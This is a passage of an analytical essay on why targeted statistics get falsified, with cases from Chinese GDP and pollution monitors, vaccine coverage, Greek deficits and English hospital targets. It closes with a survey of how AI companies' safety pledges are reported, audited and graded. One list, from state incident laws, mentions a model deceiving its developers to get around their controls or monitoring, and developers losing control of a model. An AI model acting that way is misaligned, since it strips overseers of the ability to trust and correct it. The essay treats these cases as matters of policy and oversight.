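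Lying also brings no obvious reward, because a high score may please a health minister but a low one may help a poor country attract aid. The self-assessments were clearly too generous by the external teams' standards, especially at first, but the evidence for deliberate falsification is weak.

### Pledges that states choose for themselves

A state that chooses its own target can avoid the need to lie by choosing an easy one. Suppose a government expects to cut its emissions by between 10 and 20 percent, with every value in that range equally likely. In the simple model of the reporter's choice, with a reward of 50 and a k of 4, the government gains by lying if the shortfall is 5 percentage points or less.

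| Cut pledged | Chance of really meeting it | Chance of falsely claiming to meet it | Chance of admitting a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 percent | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 15 percent | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 percent | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If a government pledges 10 percent, its report is always true, but the pledge adds nothing to what it would have done anyway. This approach works only if other states accept a low pledge. In Ryazan, the meat target was formally the province's own promise, but Moscow demanded an impossible one. Chinese prefectures also set their own growth targets, and the growth they reported still bunched just above those targets.

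*An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether review by others makes people pledge more and do more. In the experiment, 195 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth one euro each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each player 5 cents.

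Each player also stood to lose €20 in a "catastrophe", which was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Each chip above 50 cut the risk by 2 percentage points, down to zero at 100 chips, and that reduction was worth 40 cents to each player. With the 5-cent return, contributing a red chip brought its owner 45 cents and the whole group €2.25, but it cost the owner €1. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player was better off keeping the red chips.

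The players first proposed group targets, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see everyone else's proposals, pledges and contributions. In some groups the players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6, either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

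With or without grades, groups on average pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged. Review had more effect on what players said than on what they did:

- Without review, players proposed an average target of about 79 chips. Review after the pledges or at the end raised this by about 13. Review halfway through raised it by about 6, which was not statistically significant.
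- Pledges rose under all three kinds of review, though the evidence for this is weaker. They rose because players pledged more when the group had a higher target.
- Contributions did not rise significantly. The largest increase was 19 percent, in the groups that expected grades at the end, and it narrowly missed the usual standards of significance (p = 0.112). It reduced the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent.

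The experiment had only nine or ten groups of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate effect on contributions. It still gives fairly good evidence that review raises promises more reliably than it raises contributions. A government that promises more but makes little extra effort has a larger shortfall, and it would have a reason to hide this if it compiles its own figures. The students could not hide their shortfalls because the computer showed everyone's contributions, so the experiment cannot show whether review leads to false reports.

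Judging by the grades, a cautious player should pledge little. Before anyone had contributed, players gave better grades for higher pledges. But at the end, when they could compare pledges with contributions, each extra chip pledged made the grade 0.16 worse for the same contributions. A player who pledged 15 chips and gave 10 would therefore get a grade 0.8 worse than one who pledged and gave 10. Players did not respond by pledging less, perhaps because they played the real game only once and could not learn from their grades.

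Players also graded themselves, and the others never saw these grades. At the end, they gave themselves an average of 2.4, which was better than the 3.6 their fellow players gave them. They gained nothing by being generous to themselves and deceived nobody. Health ministries that assess their own performance may be similarly generous without intending to mislead the WHO.

### The Paris Agreement before its first deadlines have passed into the record

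The experiment was modelled on the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each state chooses its own climate pledge. States report on their progress, technical experts review the reports, and other states can comment on them. The agreement sets no fine for missing a pledge, so a state that falls behind can admit it and risk mainly its reputation.

By October 2026 it was still too early to test properly whether states that miss their pledges under the agreement report honestly. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the first pledges were for 2025 or 2030. States usually publish their emissions for a given year one or more years later, so most of the reports that could show a missed 2025 pledge were still to come. The first progress reports were due at the end of 2024, when states were still partway through their pledges. A state that was behind schedule then had not yet failed and had little reason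 to falsely report success.

It can also be hard to tell whether a state has missed its target. Some states pledged a limit on total emissions, while others pledged a cut relative to the size of their economy or to the emissions they would otherwise expect. A pledge based on expected emissions gives the government considerable room to change the target. If it expects 150 units and pledges to be 20 percent lower, it may emit 120. If it raises the forecast to 160, it may emit 128 and still meet the pledge. A government that can do this has little need to falsify its emissions figures.

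### Money, cut-offs, rankings and second measurements

The evidence of distortion is strongest where money was involved. The gap between reported and surveyed vaccination coverage grew when Gavi began to pay, and the World Bank changed China's score while it was seeking capital. But payment was not necessary for figures to be exaggerated, since Lim and colleagues also found large gaps during the 1980s campaign for universal childhood immunisation, which set coverage targets but did not pay per child. Money seems to have worsened an existing tendency to exaggerate, though how much depends on how far one trusts the surveys.

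The Doing Business rankings case has the best evidence of intent, because investigators could read the emails. However, it involves only a few countries in two editions, and the effect of the ranking cannot be isolated from the prospect of capital and advisory contracts. The case does show that moving the scoring from governments to an international body does not protect against falsification if that body needs something from the governments it scores.

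The case against cut-offs is weaker for aid than in the euro area. An income limit gives governments that depend on aid a reason to understate national income. But as the economy grows, the understatement needed to stay under the limit soon becomes too large, and other audiences want to see a higher figure.

The absence of a second measurement makes lying safer, though it gives nobody a motive to lie. It also lets honest overconfidence go uncorrected, as probably happened with the early health self-assessments, and makes misreporting harder to detect. Surveys revealed the vaccination gap, and without independent figures the scheme would have looked like a success. But Gavi's payments did not depend on the surveys, so a government whose reports disagreed with them could still collect its $20 a child.

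## What keeps a targeted statistic honest

A safeguard works only if it influences the people reporting a figure before they submit it, which the vaccination surveys did not do. It can assign the measurement to someone else, make punishment more likely or more severe, reduce the reward, or protect officials who report an unwelcome figure.

### Automatic air monitors

For years Chinese cities measured their own air pollution, and their superiors judged them partly by the number of "blue sky" days, when the pollution index was 100 or less. For PM10, particles of dust and soot up to 10 micrometres across, that meant at most 150 micrograms per cubic metre. In *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang examined the cities' reports for 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious break in the reported figures at the cut-off in about half of the cities. The dubious figures tended to appear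 on days when false reports would be hardest to detect.

A city can also get under the limit honestly by closing factories on a borderline day, so this bunching is not conclusive evidence of falsification. Automatic monitors, which send their readings straight to the central government, allowed a better test. Cities switched to them on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the switch. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent at once and stayed higher. If the air had not changed, the earlier reports were about 26 percent too low.

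Some of the rise may be technical, since a new machine can read higher than the old one or be placed on a dirtier street. But Greenstone and colleagues also found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones, which suggests that local motives played a part. Lowering readings by a few micrograms on borderline days could hardly have produced a gap this large, so cities had probably understated pollution on many other days too. Residents had been relying on the false figures, and after the switch they searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

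When monitors record air pollution automatically, officials can't write down a lower number, but they can still tamper with the air that reaches the monitors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked monitor inlets with cotton yarn, and a court later sent them to prison.

Fraud can also move to the people who do the measuring. China relies on specialised agencies, many of them commercial laboratories, for much of its other pollution testing. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said fraud by these agencies was still a serious problem and called for zero tolerance. An environmental code that took effect on 15 August 2026 bans them from swapping samples, altering test conditions or fabricating records.

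The campaign begins by asking the agencies to inspect themselves and list their own problems, so they are again reporting on their own work. Officials will then spot-check for omissions and sham corrections. The announcement doesn't include the number of false results or single out the automatic city monitors. But an outside laboratory is less independent when it depends for business on the factory it measures, because it has a reason to please that factory.

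### Survey teams in Chinese counties

Placing inspectors near the reporter is less drastic than replacing the reporter. In 2009 China's National Bureau of Statistics began using its own survey teams to check the figures of county governments. The bureau appointed and paid the teams, and they could report misconduct directly to it. Only 40 percent of counties had a team, so researchers could compare counties with and without one.

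Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, made this comparison for 2005 to 2018, measuring manipulation by the gap between reported growth and the growth of night-time light. After 2009 the gap shrank by 0.58 percentage points more in counties with a team than in the others. That is about 5 percent of average reported growth, which was roughly 11 percent a year.

The bureau probably did not choose counties where reporting was already becoming more honest. The teams had been collecting price and grain data since 2005, and Nian found that counties with and without teams did not diverge until the teams began policing the figures four years later. Most of the teams also grew out of rural survey teams that the authorities had assigned to randomly chosen counties in 1984, and the results were similar when the analysis used that earlier assignment.

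The reform seems to have worked by changing how sitting leaders behaved. It didn't affect how often leaders left office, and the result held when Nian looked only at changes during the same leader's tenure. Corruption did not change, but county governments put more emphasis on attracting business, and bank lending and the number of new firms rose. This is what one would expect if leaders tried harder to produce real growth once growth figures became harder to falsify.

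Under one provision of the reform, a leader could face punishment for failing to notice severe distortion in the local data, even if nobody could prove that he had ordered it. He therefore could not simply blame the statistics office.

The effect was weaker where local institutions were poor, perhaps because leaders there colluded with the survey teams or pressured them. It was also weaker for leaders with the most to gain from promotion, who most need to be restrained. The study compares one group of counties with another, so it cannot show that manipulation fell nationwide. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that provinces exaggerated more after 2008. Both findings can be right if exaggeration grew everywhere but grew less in counties with a survey team.

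How superiors respond to a detected lie can also greatly change the incentive to lie. In Nian's theoretical model, they may either subtract the false growth or disqualify the liar from promotion. In the earlier promotion contest, the prize is 80, each unit reported adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, and k is 4. Suppose an honest province has an even chance of winning, and inspectors detect 30 percent of lies of any size. If superiors only subtract the invented units, the province's best lie shrinks from 2 units to 1.4, but lying still leaves it better off than reporting honestly. If they disqualify detected liars, even the best lie lowers the province's expected gain to about 32, from the 40 it would get by reporting honestly.

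### Central compilation of provincial GDP

China has gone further with provincial GDP. Starting with the 2019 figures, the national bureau took over the calculation, so provincial offices could no longer set their own totals. A revision just before the change cut Tianjin's 2018 GDP figure by nearly 30 percent.

The provincial totals now add up to roughly the national one, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same bureau oversees both. Central compilation removes the exaggeration that used to enter during the calculation, but not false figures in the returns that firms send in, such as the output that firms in Shuangjiang county invented after the switch to central compilation.

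### Audits and fines in the European Union

When Greece under-reported its deficits, Eurostat could not inspect the government's accounts. A regulation of July 2010 gave Eurostat and the national statistical offices the power to examine the sources behind deficit figures and how officials had compiled them. According to the European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011), Eurostat could also check whether the data covered every public body they were supposed to. It would visit all member states more often for routine discussions, but could make the more thorough "methodological visits" only in exceptional cases, where it had clearly identified a serious risk.

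In the model, these powers raise k, because a minister can no longer assume that nobody will compare the report with the database. In the first year, Eurostat visited Greece several times and 11 other countries at least once. In October 2010, 18 countries sent corrected reports, mostly to fix minor errors after Eurostat had asked questions. In November, Eurostat withdrew its reservation about the Greek figures and judged them about as reliable as those of other members. However, a fraud elsewhere that gave no warning signs would not have triggered a methodological visit.

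In 2011, the EU introduced fines for misreporting through Regulation 1173/2011, which applies to countries that use the euro. The EU can fine a country up to 0.2 percent of its GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, whether intentionally or through serious negligence.

The Council of the EU fined Spain €18.93 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had left about €1.9 billion of health spending out of its accounts. Spain challenged the fine, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 2017. In 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.82 million because the province of Salzburg had not properly reported roughly €1.2 billion of debt. Both fines were for serious negligence, which is easier to prove than intent.

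These fines were about 1 percent of the hidden amount for Spain and a little over 2 percent for Austria. Spain could legally have been fined up to around €2 billion. The fines also came three years or more after the false figures, and the national government was liable for what a region had done. Unless that government recovers the money from the region, the officials who kept the accounts lose nothing.

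A much heavier fine could discourage governments from revealing false statistics. In Greece and Senegal, the truth came out after an election, when new ministers had reason to expose their predecessors. If exposing an old deficit cost the country €2 billion, new ministers might prefer to keep it hidden. The EU's rules reduce this risk by allowing a lower fine when a country cooperates.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

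An independent statistical office is meant to separate the people who compile a figure from the politicians who benefit from it. Greece set one up in 2010 under Andreas Georgiou, a statistics expert from the International Monetary Fund, and within months it had raised the 2009 deficit figure. Prosecutors began investigating Georgiou in September 2011, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*, and he spent the next 15 years defending himself.

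| Accusation | What the courts decided | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| He inflated the 2009 deficit | Cleared him three times, after prosecutors had the first two decisions annulled | Cleared in 2019 |
| He breached his duty by sending corrected figures to Eurostat without a vote of his board | Acquitted him in 2016, convicted him in 2017, upheld the conviction in 2018 | Supreme Court annulled the conviction, as reported in September 2026 |
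| He committed "simple slander" | Convicted him in 2017, upheld the conviction in 2021 | Supreme Court annulled the 2021 decision in May 2023 |

The first and most serious accusation was that Georgiou had falsified the statistics himself to justify austerity. The evidence against it is strong. Agence Europe's *Commission attests to accuracy of Greek deficit figures* (2013) reports that the European Commission confirmed the figures in January 2013, the day after the cases against him and two colleagues began. The Commission's support alone would not settle the matter, because it was one of Greece's lenders, but the Greek judges who examined the charge had no such interest and also kept dismissing it. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021) reports that Supreme Court prosecutors intervened twice to revive the charge.

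In the breach-of-duty case, an appeal court gave Georgiou a two-year suspended sentence because he had not put the revised 2006–2009 deficits to his board. The case did not depend on whether the figures were right. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, points out that the European code of practice gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for such figures. Her article is openly sympathetic to him, but the Supreme Court's deputy prosecutor reached much the same conclusion in September 2025 and proposed annulling the conviction.

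By then the European Court of Human Rights had ruled, in March 2023, that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial. Amstat News (2023) reports that the Greek government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July. It also reports that "simple slander" in Greek law covers true statements that damage someone's reputation, so statisticians could risk committing it when they correct a predecessor's numbers. The Supreme Court later agreed to reopen the breach-of-duty case, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported on 14 September 2026 that the court had annulled the conviction.

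The simple model of the reporter's choice leaves out what happened to Georgiou, because it assumes that a reporter who admits a shortfall loses only the reward. Suppose a province that admits a shortfall loses the reward of 50 and also suffers a punishment worth 50. At k = 4, the largest lie worth telling rises from 5 units to about 7.1, just as it would if the ministry doubled the reward. Statistical offices elsewhere could see what Greece did to Georgiou, but nobody has measured whether it made them more cautious.

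Giving one person sole responsibility stops a politically appointed board from voting down a true figure, but it also leaves nobody inside the office to stop a dishonest head. The arrangement worked in Greece partly because Eurostat could check the results.

### Gentler and less predictable rewards

A judge who can't improve the checking can still change the reward, most simply by replacing a cut-off with a sliding scale. In the earlier example, with ten provinces at each value from 85 to 115 and k at 4, a payment of 5 for each unit between 90 and 100 could replace the single reward of 50 at 100 units.

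| | Single reward at 100 | Sliding scale from 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Provinces that gain or break even by lying | 50 | 100 |
| Largest lie | 5 units | 1.25 units |
| Total units invented | 150 | 122.5 |
| Most that any province gains by lying | 48 | 3.1 |

The scale reduces the total falsehood only slightly and doubles the number of liars. Its main advantage, shown in the last row, is the smaller gain from lying. A province may overcome a good deal of discomfort to gain 48, but probably won't bother lying for 3.1. So the scale should work best where most officials dislike lying at least a little. However, the ministry has to pay provinces that fall well short, and any padding that remains leaves no empty band for an investigator to find.

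A sliding scale is also little use without checks, as Gavi found when it paid by the child.

Spreading the reward over several indicators is a common recommendation, and China has moved in this direction with its officials. It helps only if checking grows with the number of indicators, or if some of them come from people the reporter doesn't control. If the ministry divides the 50 equally between five indicators, the reporter can earn only 10 by lying about any one of them, and the limit on a lie falls from 5 units to about 2.2. But the same inspectors now have five figures to check. If k for each figure falls to a fifth of what it was, the limit returns to 5 and there are five figures to falsify.

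An agency can also choose the indicator after the work is done. David Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* includes this among its remedies. A ministry could wait until December to decide whether to judge nail factories by weight, number or sales. A factory that made only heavy spikes would then risk being judged by number or sales, so the safest plan would be to make nails that people want to buy. An unpredictable check can also catch collusion. In Ovruch, the farms and the procurement office made their books agree because they knew which books an auditor would compare. They could not so easily have made the railway's records agree as well.

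Managers can't plan for a standard they don't know, and may feel cheated when they learn it. Keeping the standard unknown also gives the judge a great deal of discretion. A judge with a stake in the result can use that discretion to alter it, as the World Bank's late changes to China's score show. Drawing the measure at random in public would be safer than letting officials choose it, although the draw would sometimes pick a poor one.

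### Waiting times in the English health service

These remedies matter more because targets can produce real improvement as well as false numbers. The English health service provides some of the best evidence of that improvement, along with plenty of evidence of gaming.

From 2001 to 2005 the government gave each hospital and ambulance organisation a public rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, and managers with poor results could lose their jobs. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Emergency departments had to treat, admit or discharge almost all patients within four hours. In 2002 about 23 percent of emergency patients stayed longer than four hours. By 2004 the share was about 5 percent, according to official figures.

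In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood compared this regime to Soviet planning and collected evidence of how organisations had met their targets. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also started the clock at different points, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Changing a recorded time is falsification, but the differences in classification may have come from either reclassification or different medical judgements.

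Auditors also found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists for planned treatment, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Bristol Eye Hospital's figures were accurate, but it met its target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight.

In 2009 Bevan and Richard Hamblin compared ambulance services across the United Kingdom. All four countries had the eight-minute target, but only England tied it to star ratings. England met the target, and the other three missed it by large margins. This is good evidence that the ratings had an effect, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from faster driving and how much from altered records. Bevan and Hamblin thought that performance measures work only if they damage the reputation of poor performers. If they are right, weakening the incentive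 to reduce falsification would also lose some of the real improvement.

In another 2009 study, *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested whether the four-hour target had led hospitals to neglect care it did not cover, or to make waiting times look better without improving them. They found large reductions in waiting and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted.

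I would expect a study of hospital-level results to miss some distortions, and later research found one. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used the bunching of waits at the four-hour limit to estimate what would have happened without the limit. Hospitals shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes, but they also admitted more people, some of whom received very little treatment. Even an unnecessary admission ends the measured wait, so this was partly gaming. But deaths among affected patients also fell by 14 percent, a result that hospitals can't easily falsify.

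The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bevan and Hood mostly collected cases where someone had already found a problem, so their evidence shows that gaming occurred but not how common it was. Kelman and Friedman measured average effects across hospitals, which could be good even if a minority cheated. The ambulance figures are harder to interpret because the services that had to meet the target also recorded the times, and nobody audited those records systematically.

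## How AI safety pledges are reported and scored now

Like the English ambulance services, companies that make AI safety pledges supply most of the evidence on whether they keep them. States make few of these pledges. At the end of 2026, no treaty appears to grade governments on AI commitments, so governments have no such score to falsify. Any claim about how a score would affect their reports is therefore a forecast.

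The pledges mostly concern "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They cover severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or its developers losing control of it.

| Arrangement | Who reports | What they report | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies | A safety framework | No official body | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | Companies | Answers to a questionnaire | The OECD publishes the answers without grading them | None |
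| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Companies | Frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Companies | Frameworks, critical safety incidents | State authorities | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Companies | Results of their own controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the board | None |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Two governments | Warnings of serious incidents | Nobody | None |

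### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

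This resembles the Paris Agreement in design, since each company chooses its own limits and reports on them. But the Seoul text sets up no expert review. Under it, companies should be open with the public, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share those details with trusted parties, such as their home governments. They may change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons.

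The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list of signatories in February 2025. By December 2025 there were 20 signatories, and 12 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Of the other eight, six had no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework.

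Two of the missing frameworks had still not appeared by the summer of 2026, well over a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found none from France's Mistral or China's Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder. The index records that Anthropic and Meta have "substantially implemented" their frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still working on theirs. It attributes Anthropic's status to the company's own survey answer, and the identical wording for Meta suggests the same origin. The index's reviewers nevertheless graded the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind higher than Meta's. Both judgements can be right, because a company can fully implement a weak framework.

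Companies can also change the pledge. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

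None of this is falsification, since Anthropic published the new version and the Seoul text allows revisions. But anyone judging whether the company kept its promise must first decide which version to judge it against. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

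### Questionnaires and incident reports

The G7 countries have a separate scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes every submission in full. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had taken part. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, nor had the three Chinese companies, which are based outside the G7.

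The companies supply all the evidence in these submissions. The OECD has compared the answers in a report, but the scheme awards no grades. The index gives companies credit for submitting, but the indicator it uses only tracks whether they took part.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Until formal standards are ready, in August 2027 or later, a company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. If Mistral has done so, the AI Office may be able to read a framework that the public cannot.

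The code and two American state laws also require companies to report accidents. The code's deadlines run from 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both state laws, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an authority within 24 hours.

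Both state laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developers to get around their controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

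These definitions leave companies some discretion. If thieves copy a model's weights but the theft injures nobody, it does not meet the first definition. The fourth requires a company to judge how much the deception has raised the risk, and that same company would have to report the incident. The 72 hours in New York start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. English ambulance services could similarly choose when to start the clock, though a court could test whether a company had a "reasonable belief".

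A low count of incidents would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that a company's models are safe, that its staff miss problems, or that the company classifies problems as minor. Low crime figures were ambiguous in the same way in the police departments Campbell described.

Companies also share some warnings with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an agreement to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had "successfully shared" such information. It did not say which companies had shared it or what kinds of incident it covered, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

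Self-reports are not always flattering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. That answer could only hurt its grade, and the institute would have had trouble finding it out in any other way. (It describes the company's own policy, which does not exempt it from state law.)

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump's administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding".

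Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also promise to prevent their models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and gets problems fixed. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and both send reports to an independent committee of the company's board.

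The external auditor is the most important addition, because companies have so far done much of their own safety testing. But the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Each could therefore end up with a different auditor applying different tests, and clean reports from two companies might not be comparable.

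The auditor also reports to the company's board, which helps directors who want to know the truth but adds little for the public unless the company publishes the findings. The board has an interest in a favourable result, and so does an auditor who hopes to keep the contract, as with the commercial laboratories that test pollution for Chinese factories. A shared auditor with a published method would reduce both problems.

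The accord contains nothing about how well the United States is doing. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord, but the companies make the promises and produce the reports.

### Report cards on companies

Since governments have not graded these pledges, outsiders have tried. Their methods differ mainly in what they count as evidence.

| Scorer | What it scores | Latest result | Evidence from the companies themselves |
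|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety practices of 9 companies | Grades from C+ to F | Most of it |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | The text of 12 safety frameworks | 8 to 34 percent | All of it |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | 16 companies' commitments to the White House in 2023 | 13 to 83 percent | All of it |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight promises that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and labelling AI-generated content. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point if it had published documents showing that it met the indicator. The average score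 was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest and Apple lowest.

The scorers deliberately ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis because they considered this fairer. They acknowledge that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it didn't disclose what it had done. This matters most for protecting model weights, which had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in public. Some of the 11 largely don't develop their own models, so they may have had little to protect.

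Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each of the frameworks promised in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

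These marks measure what a company promises rather than what it does, so a company could raise its score by adding a paragraph to its framework and changing nothing else. The study is most useful for showing how little the frameworks commit anyone to. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe". Passages on pausing development often used phrases such as "may consider", which would let a company truthfully report that it had kept its word whether or not it paused.

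The Future of Life Institute's index has the broadest evidence. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered material on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey? |
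|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that does not answer gives the reviewers less to credit, though companies with better practices may also be more willing to describe them. xAI had answered for every earlier edition but did not for this one, and its grade fell from D to F. The index also criticises xAI's practices, so not answering is probably only part of the reason.

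The institute does not calculate what share of its evidence comes from the companies, but its list of indicators gives a rough idea. Four of the 37 indicators are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that outside researchers designed. A few others, such as those on safety incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers, draw partly on journalism and other third parties. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

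Other features of the index also limit what an outsider can learn from a grade. The reviewers weigh the indicators within each area as they see fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody else can recalculate the result. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A reader who disagrees with that call would not count endorsing it as a safety practice.

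Companies face no formal penalty for a bad grade. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. That is plausible, but there is little clear evidence of it in the latest grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but it may have been responding to new laws that were about to take effect. Other companies weakened their pledges.

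The legal penalties for breaking a pledge are uncertain too. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company with a vague framework is also harder to fine, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose.

### What governments have promised

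The most prominent new understanding between states is between the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the two governments would set up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

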